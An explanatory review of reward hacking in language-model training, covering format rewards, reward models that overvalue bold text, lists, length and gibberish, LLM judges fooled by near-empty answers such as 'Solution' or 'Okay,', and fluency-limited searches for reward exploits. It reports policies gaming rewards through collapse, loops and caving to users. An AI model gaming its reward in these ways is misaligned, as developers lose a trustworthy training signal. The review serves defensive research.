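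If strange text scores the same as a normal version of it, the reward doesn't favor the strangeness directly, but it may still do so indirectly. Llama-3.2-3B switched from Ukrainian to English and solved more problems in English, although the checker would have given the same reward to a Ukrainian translation of the same solution. Similarly, the program that marked PURE's repetitive answers correct gave them no more reward than it gave clean ones.

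### Changing only one thing

Bold is easy to test because a program can delete the asterisks that mark it and leave every word in place. Changing the length or tone of an answer means rewriting it, usually with another language model, and the rewrite may change other things too.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how comparing a text's reward before and after a rewrite can mislead. A reward model gave a score of −7.6 to a film review full of typos, beginning "It wsa great to see". GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant instead of a vowel, and the score rose to −5.6. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the two-point rise can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

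They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. It still scored −5.6, so the first letter had no effect on the score. Their method compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, rather than with the original. The accidental changes cancel out if the rewriter makes the same kinds of change in both directions.

On widely used reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than this method did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards length may come from faulty comparisons.

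### Format rewards pay for formatting on purpose

Some training setups deliberately reward formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for R1-Zero that gives equal weight to using the required tags and answering correctly. If each is worth 1 point, a wrong answer with the tags scores the same as a correct answer without them.

Suppose that early in training only half the responses in a group of eight use the tags, and only two are right.

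| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with tags | 1 | 2 | +1.89 |
| Right, without tags | 1 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, with tags | 3 | 1 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, without tags | 3 | 0 | −1.13 |

The update makes three wrong answers more probable because they have the right tags. Once every response has the tags, they all earn the format point and it cancels out, so wrong answers get negative advantages again.

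This may be one reason *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* warns that mixing format and correctness rewards can destabilise training when format errors are frequent. The paper recommends teaching the format with examples before reinforcement learning starts. This advice is based on the developers' experience rather than a controlled comparison.

A model can also use a rewarded format where it doesn't belong. The GLM models put special markers around the final answer to a checkable question so that a program can find it. The developers gave a minimal reward to any response that used these markers on an open-ended question, which has no final answer to mark.

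### The reward rose while the coding got worse

DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for maths, coding and logic because they had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. Their reward model for helpfulness had the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that during training with this model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The developers therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

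The developers plausibly blame flaws in the reward model, but their graph doesn't show which features of the text the reward model overvalued. Training on general questions might also have weakened the language model's coding, even with an accurate reward. Scoring pairs of answers with the same content would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers had already seen rewards rise while quality fell. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a learned reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Moderate training produced summaries that people liked better. With much more training, the reward model's scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less.

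Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimised policies against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the change in the true score roughly followed

true score = d · (α − β · ln d)

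where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true score rises and then falls back to where it started.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 400 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 784 | 28 | 0.0 |

Larger reward models and more training data made the problem less severe. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, as DeepSeek does with its 400-step limit, but neither method corrects the reward model.

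### Lists, bold text and length

More recent experiments identify particular features that reward models favor. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) collected 200 answers for each of several features, removed the feature from each answer, and had different models compare the two versions. An unbiased model would prefer each version about half the time. The table shows how often each model preferred the version with the feature.

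| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to reduce several other biases. It has a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists, so reducing some biases can apparently make another worse.

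Very little data can create a preference like this. When Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a reward model's training data, the model preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding at most about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which the version with a list always won raised this to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Similarly, in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained with 0.7% biased pairs for bold and 1.4% for lists preferred bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

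People like lists too, so some of this preference is legitimate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined data used to train several reward models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When the researchers rewrote answers to add such structure, the models they tested preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

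A reward model can strengthen a mild preference even when it has learned it accurately. Most reward models are trained so that

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

A preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. If a reward model adds 0.64 for a list, the version with the list scores higher every time the content is the same, although people would choose it only about two thirds of the time. A policy trained to maximise the score would therefore tend to use lists everywhere. The annotators may also have chosen the answers with lists partly because the content was better, which would make their real preference for lists weaker.

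Reward models' preferences for jargon and vagueness are harder to defend than their preference for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority about 15% of the time for structure, but more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. Such a reward model could therefore make text harder to follow by rewarding technical words that readers don't want.

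Reward models can be biased towards long answers or against them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models chose correct answers over incorrect ones on grade-school maths problems, with the correct answer written in either about 170 words or about 480. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

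Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlated weakly with how closely a text matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some models. A policy might therefore get slightly more reward by writing more like one model and less like another, even if readers saw no improvement.

Other tests check whether style can outweigh correctness. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), RM-Bench includes hard pairs in which the right answer is short or plain and the wrong one is longer or more heavily formatted. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds a similar test, using pairs in which people voted for the shorter answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

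A reward model can pass such tests and still reward formatting. Suppose it adds 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for bold text. It will always score a plain right answer above a bold wrong one, but it will also score a bold right answer above a plain right one. As the policy gets more answers right, the bonus for bold may account for a growing share of the differences in reward.

These features are at least easy to track during training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures them by counting characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold. *SteerRM* (2026) finds internal features that respond to formatting and recur across reward models, including one that detects bold markers. Similar corrections may therefore work on several reward models.

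### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's strange habit of mentioning goblins to one reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. "Nerdy", a personality users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

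The company compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

This is good evidence that the reward favoured text that mentioned goblins, but the outputs differed in other ways too. The ones with goblins may also have been more playful, which the reward was designed to encourage. A stricter test would replace "little goblin" with "little bug" in the same output and score it again.

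The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward did not apply. OpenAI suspects this happened partly because it reused model outputs as training examples, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. That model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The company has since removed the reward and filtered the words from its training data. But once a habit is in the training examples, it can persist after the reward is removed. A test of a model's current reward could therefore show no preference for a habit that an earlier reward created.

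### Answers with almost nothing in them

Many training systems use a language model as a judge to grade responses as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept responses that contain no answer, even though this method might seem safer than predicting people's preferences.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers first noticed a judge rewarding empty answers in a training run that had collapsed. Responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence had risen sharply. The model was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently marked them correct.

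They then gave various judges ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to questions from five datasets. None of these responses answers the question, so every acceptance is a false positive. The last column shows the highest false-positive rate for any single response on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
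| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the single word "Solution" as a correct answer 90.5% of the time. A policy that solves 70% of these problems would therefore get more reward by writing only that word than by trying to answer. The reward here directly encourages the collapse, rather than just failing to prevent it.

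The last two judges in the table both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 judged answers, which seems to account for most of the improvement. For Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solutions cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong. On ordinary answers, Master-RM still agreed with people about as often as GPT-4o did. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.

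Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt also helped in some cases. For Qwen2.5-72B, it reduced the average false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question to assess the answer.

A response can also fool a judge by being vague. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes an early experiment in which a model trained for more than 500 iterations answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10". Some judges gave such answers a high reward. In another run, a weak checker for questions about several images led to a collapse in every subject, including science and maths, which had good checkers.

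## What does a reward test miss if it searches only fluent text?

A reward test that searches only fluent text misses undeserved rewards for any text that its definition of fluency excludes. A limit on perplexity excludes most gibberish but allows loops, while a limit on total log-probability excludes long answers, even if every sentence is ordinary. Long training runs have produced gibberish, loops and very long answers, so the choice of limit affects which faults developers find before training.

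### Why search before training?

Developers search for bad outputs with high rewards so they can fix the reward before a policy learns to exploit it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the only reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness had been to train a policy against it and see how long exploitation took to appear. This is expensive, and small problems are easy to miss.

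*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives similar advice for programs that check maths answers, tool calls and code. It recommends fuzzing them before training, which means running them on many unusual inputs to see which wrong answers they accept.

An unrestricted search tends to find nonsense. *It Takes Two* (2024) reports that common attacks on reward models often produce sentences that the policy is extremely unlikely to write. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report perplexities of 1 million to 100 million for strings from gradient-based attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to choose tokens. They argue that a real policy would never write such strings during training, so they look for strings with perplexities of 1 to 100.

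### Three ways to limit the search

The search looks for the bad response y to a prompt x with the highest reward r(x, y), subject to a limit such as one of these:

average limit: −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) ≤ c

total limit: −Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) ≤ B

judge limit: J(x, y) ≥ q

N is the number of tokens, p is usually the starting model's probability for each token, and J is a judge's rating of how natural the text is. The developers choose c, B and q. The average limit limits perplexity, since an average of 3 nats per token is a perplexity of e³, or about 20.

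Many searches subtract a penalty from the reward instead of setting a strict limit. A KL penalty summed over the response is a soft version of the total limit. If the searching policy always writes the same response, its KL divergence from the starting model is exactly −Σ ln p(tokenᵢ). A policy that varies its responses gets a smaller penalty.

The search also needs a way to recognise a bad response, because a high reward for a good answer isn't a fault.

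### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model to recognise bad responses. They train a policy to write text that the target reward model scores above a threshold and the second one scores very low. The policy starts as a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its early output stays close to normal language.

The search found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 79% to 100% of the pairs they checked.

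The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to a reward model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded, and policies could train for about three times as many steps before exploiting the reward. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a "Hacker" policy to earn high rewards and an "Auditor" to detect its exploits from the reward model's internal activations. A KL penalty limits the Hacker's search to plausible language, so that it doesn't just find degenerate text with a high score. In later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for responses it flags as exploitative.

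With Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the rate at which the policy gave in to a user's mistaken objections from 67.6% to 36.4%. But an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit didn't always detect another. Its detection score was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between code exploits and the other kinds, compared with 0.50 for guessing. An Auditor trained on fluent exploits may therefore be poor at detecting gibberish.

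*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) builds a response one token at a time. At each position, the method considers only the tokens that are most probable under a policy, then chooses one that combines a misleading reward with a high probability. This excludes a very improbable word even when the rest of the text is normal, which a limit on average probability does not.

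Li and colleagues search for short strings that make a judge accept a wrong answer. They start with tokens to which the judge assigns high probability and extend the most promising strings to at most seven tokens. Some of the strings are ordinary text, such as "Okay,", which Qwen3-30B accepted as the whole response to 85% of the MATH problems tested. The strings worked less well when the researchers added them to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution with them. Success rates were then 58.1% on Omni-Judge and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

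### What does each limit allow?

The invented responses below show how the average limit of 3 nats per token differs from the total limit of 500 nats.

| Response | Tokens | Average | Total | Average limit | Total limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word salad | 100 | 9 | 900 | Fails | Fails |
| Loop | 2,000 | 0.05 | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| Answer with five foreign words | 100 | 1.55 | 155 | Passes | Passes |
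| Fluent long answer | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Empty answer | 1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Fails | Passes |

In the third row, the five foreign words are single tokens at 12 nats each, and the other 95 tokens are at 1 nat each. The average is low because the ordinary words outnumber the foreign ones. Even 18 foreign words out of 100 would pass, with an average of 2.98.

Gibberish can pass in the same way. Twenty tokens of gibberish at 9 nats per token would fail alone but pass in a response that also had 48 fluent tokens at 0.5. A limit on the average could therefore allow the kind of text that Bukharin and colleagues found, with gibberish in the middle of a long response.

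The total limit rejects the fluent 2,000-token answer, even though a reasoning model may often write answers like it. Any particular long answer is improbable because the model could have written so many others. At 0.5 nats per token, the limit allows only 1,000 tokens.

The empty answer contains only the token that ends the response. The table uses an assumed 1 in 100,000 chance that the starting model stops immediately, which is about 11.5 nats. This single improbable choice exceeds the average limit but stays within the total limit.

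A judge reads the response as a whole, so it can reject both the loop and the word salad. Whether it rejects the other rows depends on its instructions. A judge that checks only for natural sentences would probably accept the long answer, while one that checks for a consistent language might reject the five foreign words.

### Why does repeated text count as fluent?

Repeated text is easy to predict. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating a text two, three or four times lowered its perplexity, and that even repeating the last token once changed it significantly. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same problem with Llama-3.1-8B, under which some incoherent but highly repetitive answers had very low perplexity.

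The effect also grows with repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeated a sentence many times and found that the probability the model assigned to the next copy rose almost every time.

Repetition can make nonsense look fluent. Suppose a 20-token word salad averages 9 nats per token in the first copy and 0.05 in each later one. A single copy fails a fluency limit of 3 nats per token, but four copies in a row average about 2.3 and pass.

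Training data often contains a lot of repetitive text, so a model may learn to continue repetition as it learns to predict the data, according to earlier work summarised in *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025). Other researchers attribute loops to mechanisms inside the trained network that copy earlier text.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested 17 models for a simple kind of loop. Each test began with two random tokens and repeatedly added the model's most probable next token, using only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M came to repeat a single token forever from 43% of the starts, but GPT-Neo-125M did so from 5%. The two models are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text, so the training text alone can't explain the difference.

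The test used very little context, and in four of six models these loops disappeared when the context grew to 16 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about loops in long responses. But it suggests that two starting models of similar size could assign quite different perplexities to the same loop.

A loop that passes the limit may reveal a real fault, since PURE produced repetitive answers that earned full reward. A developer who filters out repetition to get more natural examples would miss faults of this kind.

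### Which forms of drift does each limit exclude?

The table applies the same limits, 3 nats per token and 500 nats in total, to the five forms of drift. The judge in the fourth column checks only whether the text reads naturally. If a limit excludes a form of drift, the search can't find undeserved rewards for it.

| Form | Average limit | Total limit | Judge | Has a run reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
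| Language mixing | Excludes only heavy mixing | Excludes it mainly in long answers | Probably excludes heavy mixing | Yes, R1-Zero |
| Length growth | Doesn't exclude it | Excludes it | Probably doesn't exclude it | Yes, R1-Zero and *Closing the Loop* |
| Odd formatting | Excludes some very short outputs | Rarely excludes it in short answers | Excludes stray tags but probably not bold text | Yes, in the small tool-calling model of Hao and colleagues |
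| Repetition | Doesn't exclude most loops | Excludes only extremely long loops | Excludes it | Yes, PURE and Kevin |
| Hard-to-read reasoning | Excludes gibberish but not new meanings | Excludes all but short gibberish | Excludes gibberish but not new meanings | Yes, o3 and *CWM* |

A language switch can be less improbable than the first row suggests. If a model answers a Ukrainian question entirely in English, the first English word may be very improbable, but each later word is easy to predict from the English before it. A limit on the average improbability per word would usually allow the whole answer.

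When a model gives a familiar word a new meaning, as o3 did with "scoreboard", the text still passes every limit on fluency. The search could in principle find such text, but people reading the results probably wouldn't notice anything strange.

These exclusions matter only if the reward depends on the excluded text, as it may with a learned reward model or a judge that reads the whole response.

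### How well does a fluent search predict training?

Li and colleagues also trained policies against some of the judges they had searched. In the main experiment, they trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on MATH problems for 500 steps. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of 8,000.

| Judge | MATH problems where at least one string fooled it | Result of training against it |
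|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 5 of 10 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |
| general-verifier | 0% | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |

The search predicted problems with Qwen3-30B, but the policy mostly exploited the judge with empty responses. These made up 88% of the wrong outputs that the judge accepted across the MATH runs and a second set on GSM8K. The search had not tested an empty response because it tried only strings of one to seven tokens.

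The search still helped. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B to reject the strings they had found, along with realistic wrong answers, and repeated the experiments. The number of accepted empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74, and no run collapsed. This is good evidence that training a reward model to reject one kind of exploit can sometimes protect it against another kind that the search missed.

Omni-Judge was vulnerable mainly to special markers from chat templates, which the small policy never learned to use. A larger policy or a longer run might have found them.

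The failure of general-verifier had a different cause. The policy wrote solutions that stopped before giving an answer, and the verifier generated one itself while grading, then accepted the solution. Such text can be fluent, but it is much longer than seven tokens. Li and colleagues had also tested this judge only with strings found for other models. A search can therefore miss fluent exploits too if it covers only short responses or uses only strings found for another model.

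The details of the test also matter. Zhao and colleagues reported that general-verifier accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of MATH problems. Later tests on MATH used ten simple strings taken from their work, and none of them ever fooled it. A different prompt could explain the discrepancy.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch between tests and training. They trained a small verifier to judge maths answers more accurately, and its recall on a difficult set of answers rose from 49% to 62%. But during training against this verifier, the policy learned to exploit it with single symbols and gibberish. The policy's best average on six maths tests was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when it trained against the original verifier. A reward test that searched only fluent text would probably have excluded these outputs.

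### How high can gibberish score?

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed the fluency limit almost completely. In one version of their method, a language model writes a response, and a fixed random table replaces each token with another. The reward model scores the resulting gibberish. GRPO then updates the language model on its original tokens, with no KL penalty, so the language model gradually learns which tokens turn into high-scoring gibberish.

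Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

| Text | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Scrambled responses before training | −18.15 |
| Scrambled responses after training | 43.78 |

After training, all 800 scrambled responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. For a request to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the reward model gave 43.75 to strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule" mixed with fragments of several languages, and 30.63 to GPT-5's story. The method also worked against a second reward model.

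The low scores for random tokens suggest that a policy would usually lose reward if it began to write arbitrary nonsense, so it might never reach the gibberish that scores well. Zhang and colleagues avoided this obstacle by starting the search in gibberish. Their results show that a leading reward model can greatly overvalue some gibberish, but they don't show that an ordinary training run would find it.

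When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty, it went from writing normal text to writing nonsense that scored highly. A modern reward model might be harder to exploit in this way than their simple sentiment classifier.

The reward also depended on the length of the gibberish. In another version of the experiment, responses cut to 1,792 tokens or fewer scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about 7 to more than 30. A search limited to short responses would have missed this jump.

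### The case for searching fluent text

The best reason for searching only fluent text is that developers can repair only some of a reward model's errors. Bukharin and colleagues got the best policies when they added about 1,000 bad examples to the reward model's training data. Adding more made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. If developers can add only a limited number of examples, it makes sense to choose those the policy is most likely to write.

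Limiting the search to fluent text also greatly reduces the number of responses to score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used ten reward models to score every possible single-token response to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token responses, but only 400 if just 20 tokens are plausible at each position.

Fluent exploits are also harder to notice during training. Developers can watch for a sudden rise in gibberish and stop the run, but they may not notice a convincing but wrong answer. PURE collapsed so quickly that developers may have only a few steps to react, which weakens this argument somewhat.

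The case for searching only fluent text is strongest for short runs. In one set of experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, the policy reached its best performance after only 50 steps. For a run that short, text close to the starting model's is probably the right place to search.

### Why does the starting model become a poor guide?

A long run produces so much text that even very improbable words appear. A word with a surprisal of 12 nats has about a 6 in a million chance of being sampled. Suppose a run generates 512 responses of 5,000 tokens at each of 1,000 steps, or 2.56 billion tokens in total. If the word had the same chance at every position, it would appear about 16,000 times, even if the policy never changed.

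Once the word appears, training can make it more common. A 100-token answer with 40 foreign words at 12 nats each and 60 ordinary tokens at 1 nat each averages 5.4 nats under the starting model, so it fails the limit of 3. If training raises the probability of each foreign word to 0.30, each falls to about 1.2 nats, and the average under the new policy is 1.08. A search that still used the starting model would reject this answer, even though it is now within the limit under the new policy.

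This would be less of a problem if training kept the policy as close to the starting model as the search stays. The KL penalties in long reasoning runs are usually too weak for that, and many runs have none, so the search tests only part of the text that the policy can reach.

### Other ways to design the test

A tester could instead measure fluency with later checkpoints from a long run. In the example above, the late checkpoint would allow the answer with 40 foreign words. The searches by Beigi and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used either the judge itself or a model from before the run, so they provide no direct evidence of how well this works.

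The main difficulty is that developers need checkpoints from a long run to test the reward they plan to use in one. They could use checkpoints from an earlier model or a smaller trial run, but those might have drifted differently. A checkpoint from a collapsed model could also treat almost any gibberish as fluent.

Another option is to repeat the search with several limits. The invented results below are for a reward model that gives good answers an average score of 17.

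| Limit on the average | Highest reward for a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9 |
| 3 nats | 13 |
| 6 nats | 19 |
| No limit | 40 |

This reward model becomes unreliable somewhere between 3 and 6 nats. During training, the developers could use the starting model to measure the policy's responses and inspect the run if the average approached 3 nats. They would need a separate check for repetitive loops, because these keep the average low.

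*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a method that could produce such a table. It finds prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model and keeps the best ones at different levels of fluency. The researchers tested it on internal features rather than rewards but suggest it could work for other goals that allow gradient-based search.

Developers can also start the search from text from earlier training runs. This alternative has the most direct support of the three, since Zhao and colleagues fooled many judges with near-empty responses derived from one collapsed run.

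Outputs from earlier runs are less useful for testing a reward model if they aren't extreme enough. Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, then checked whether the outputs fooled the reward models. Human annotators judged that they did in 18% to 24% of pairs, far less often than outputs from the dedicated search. Many were good answers with small oddities, such as too much formatting. But these policies had trained for only 150 to 240 steps, so the comparison doesn't show what a run of several thousand steps would produce.

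A weakness in one reward model may be absent in another. The exploits that Bukharin and colleagues found transferred only weakly or not at all between the three large reward models, unlike the simple openings that fooled many judges. Old outputs are therefore probably most useful as starting points for a new search, which can change them until they exploit the reward model that developers plan to use.
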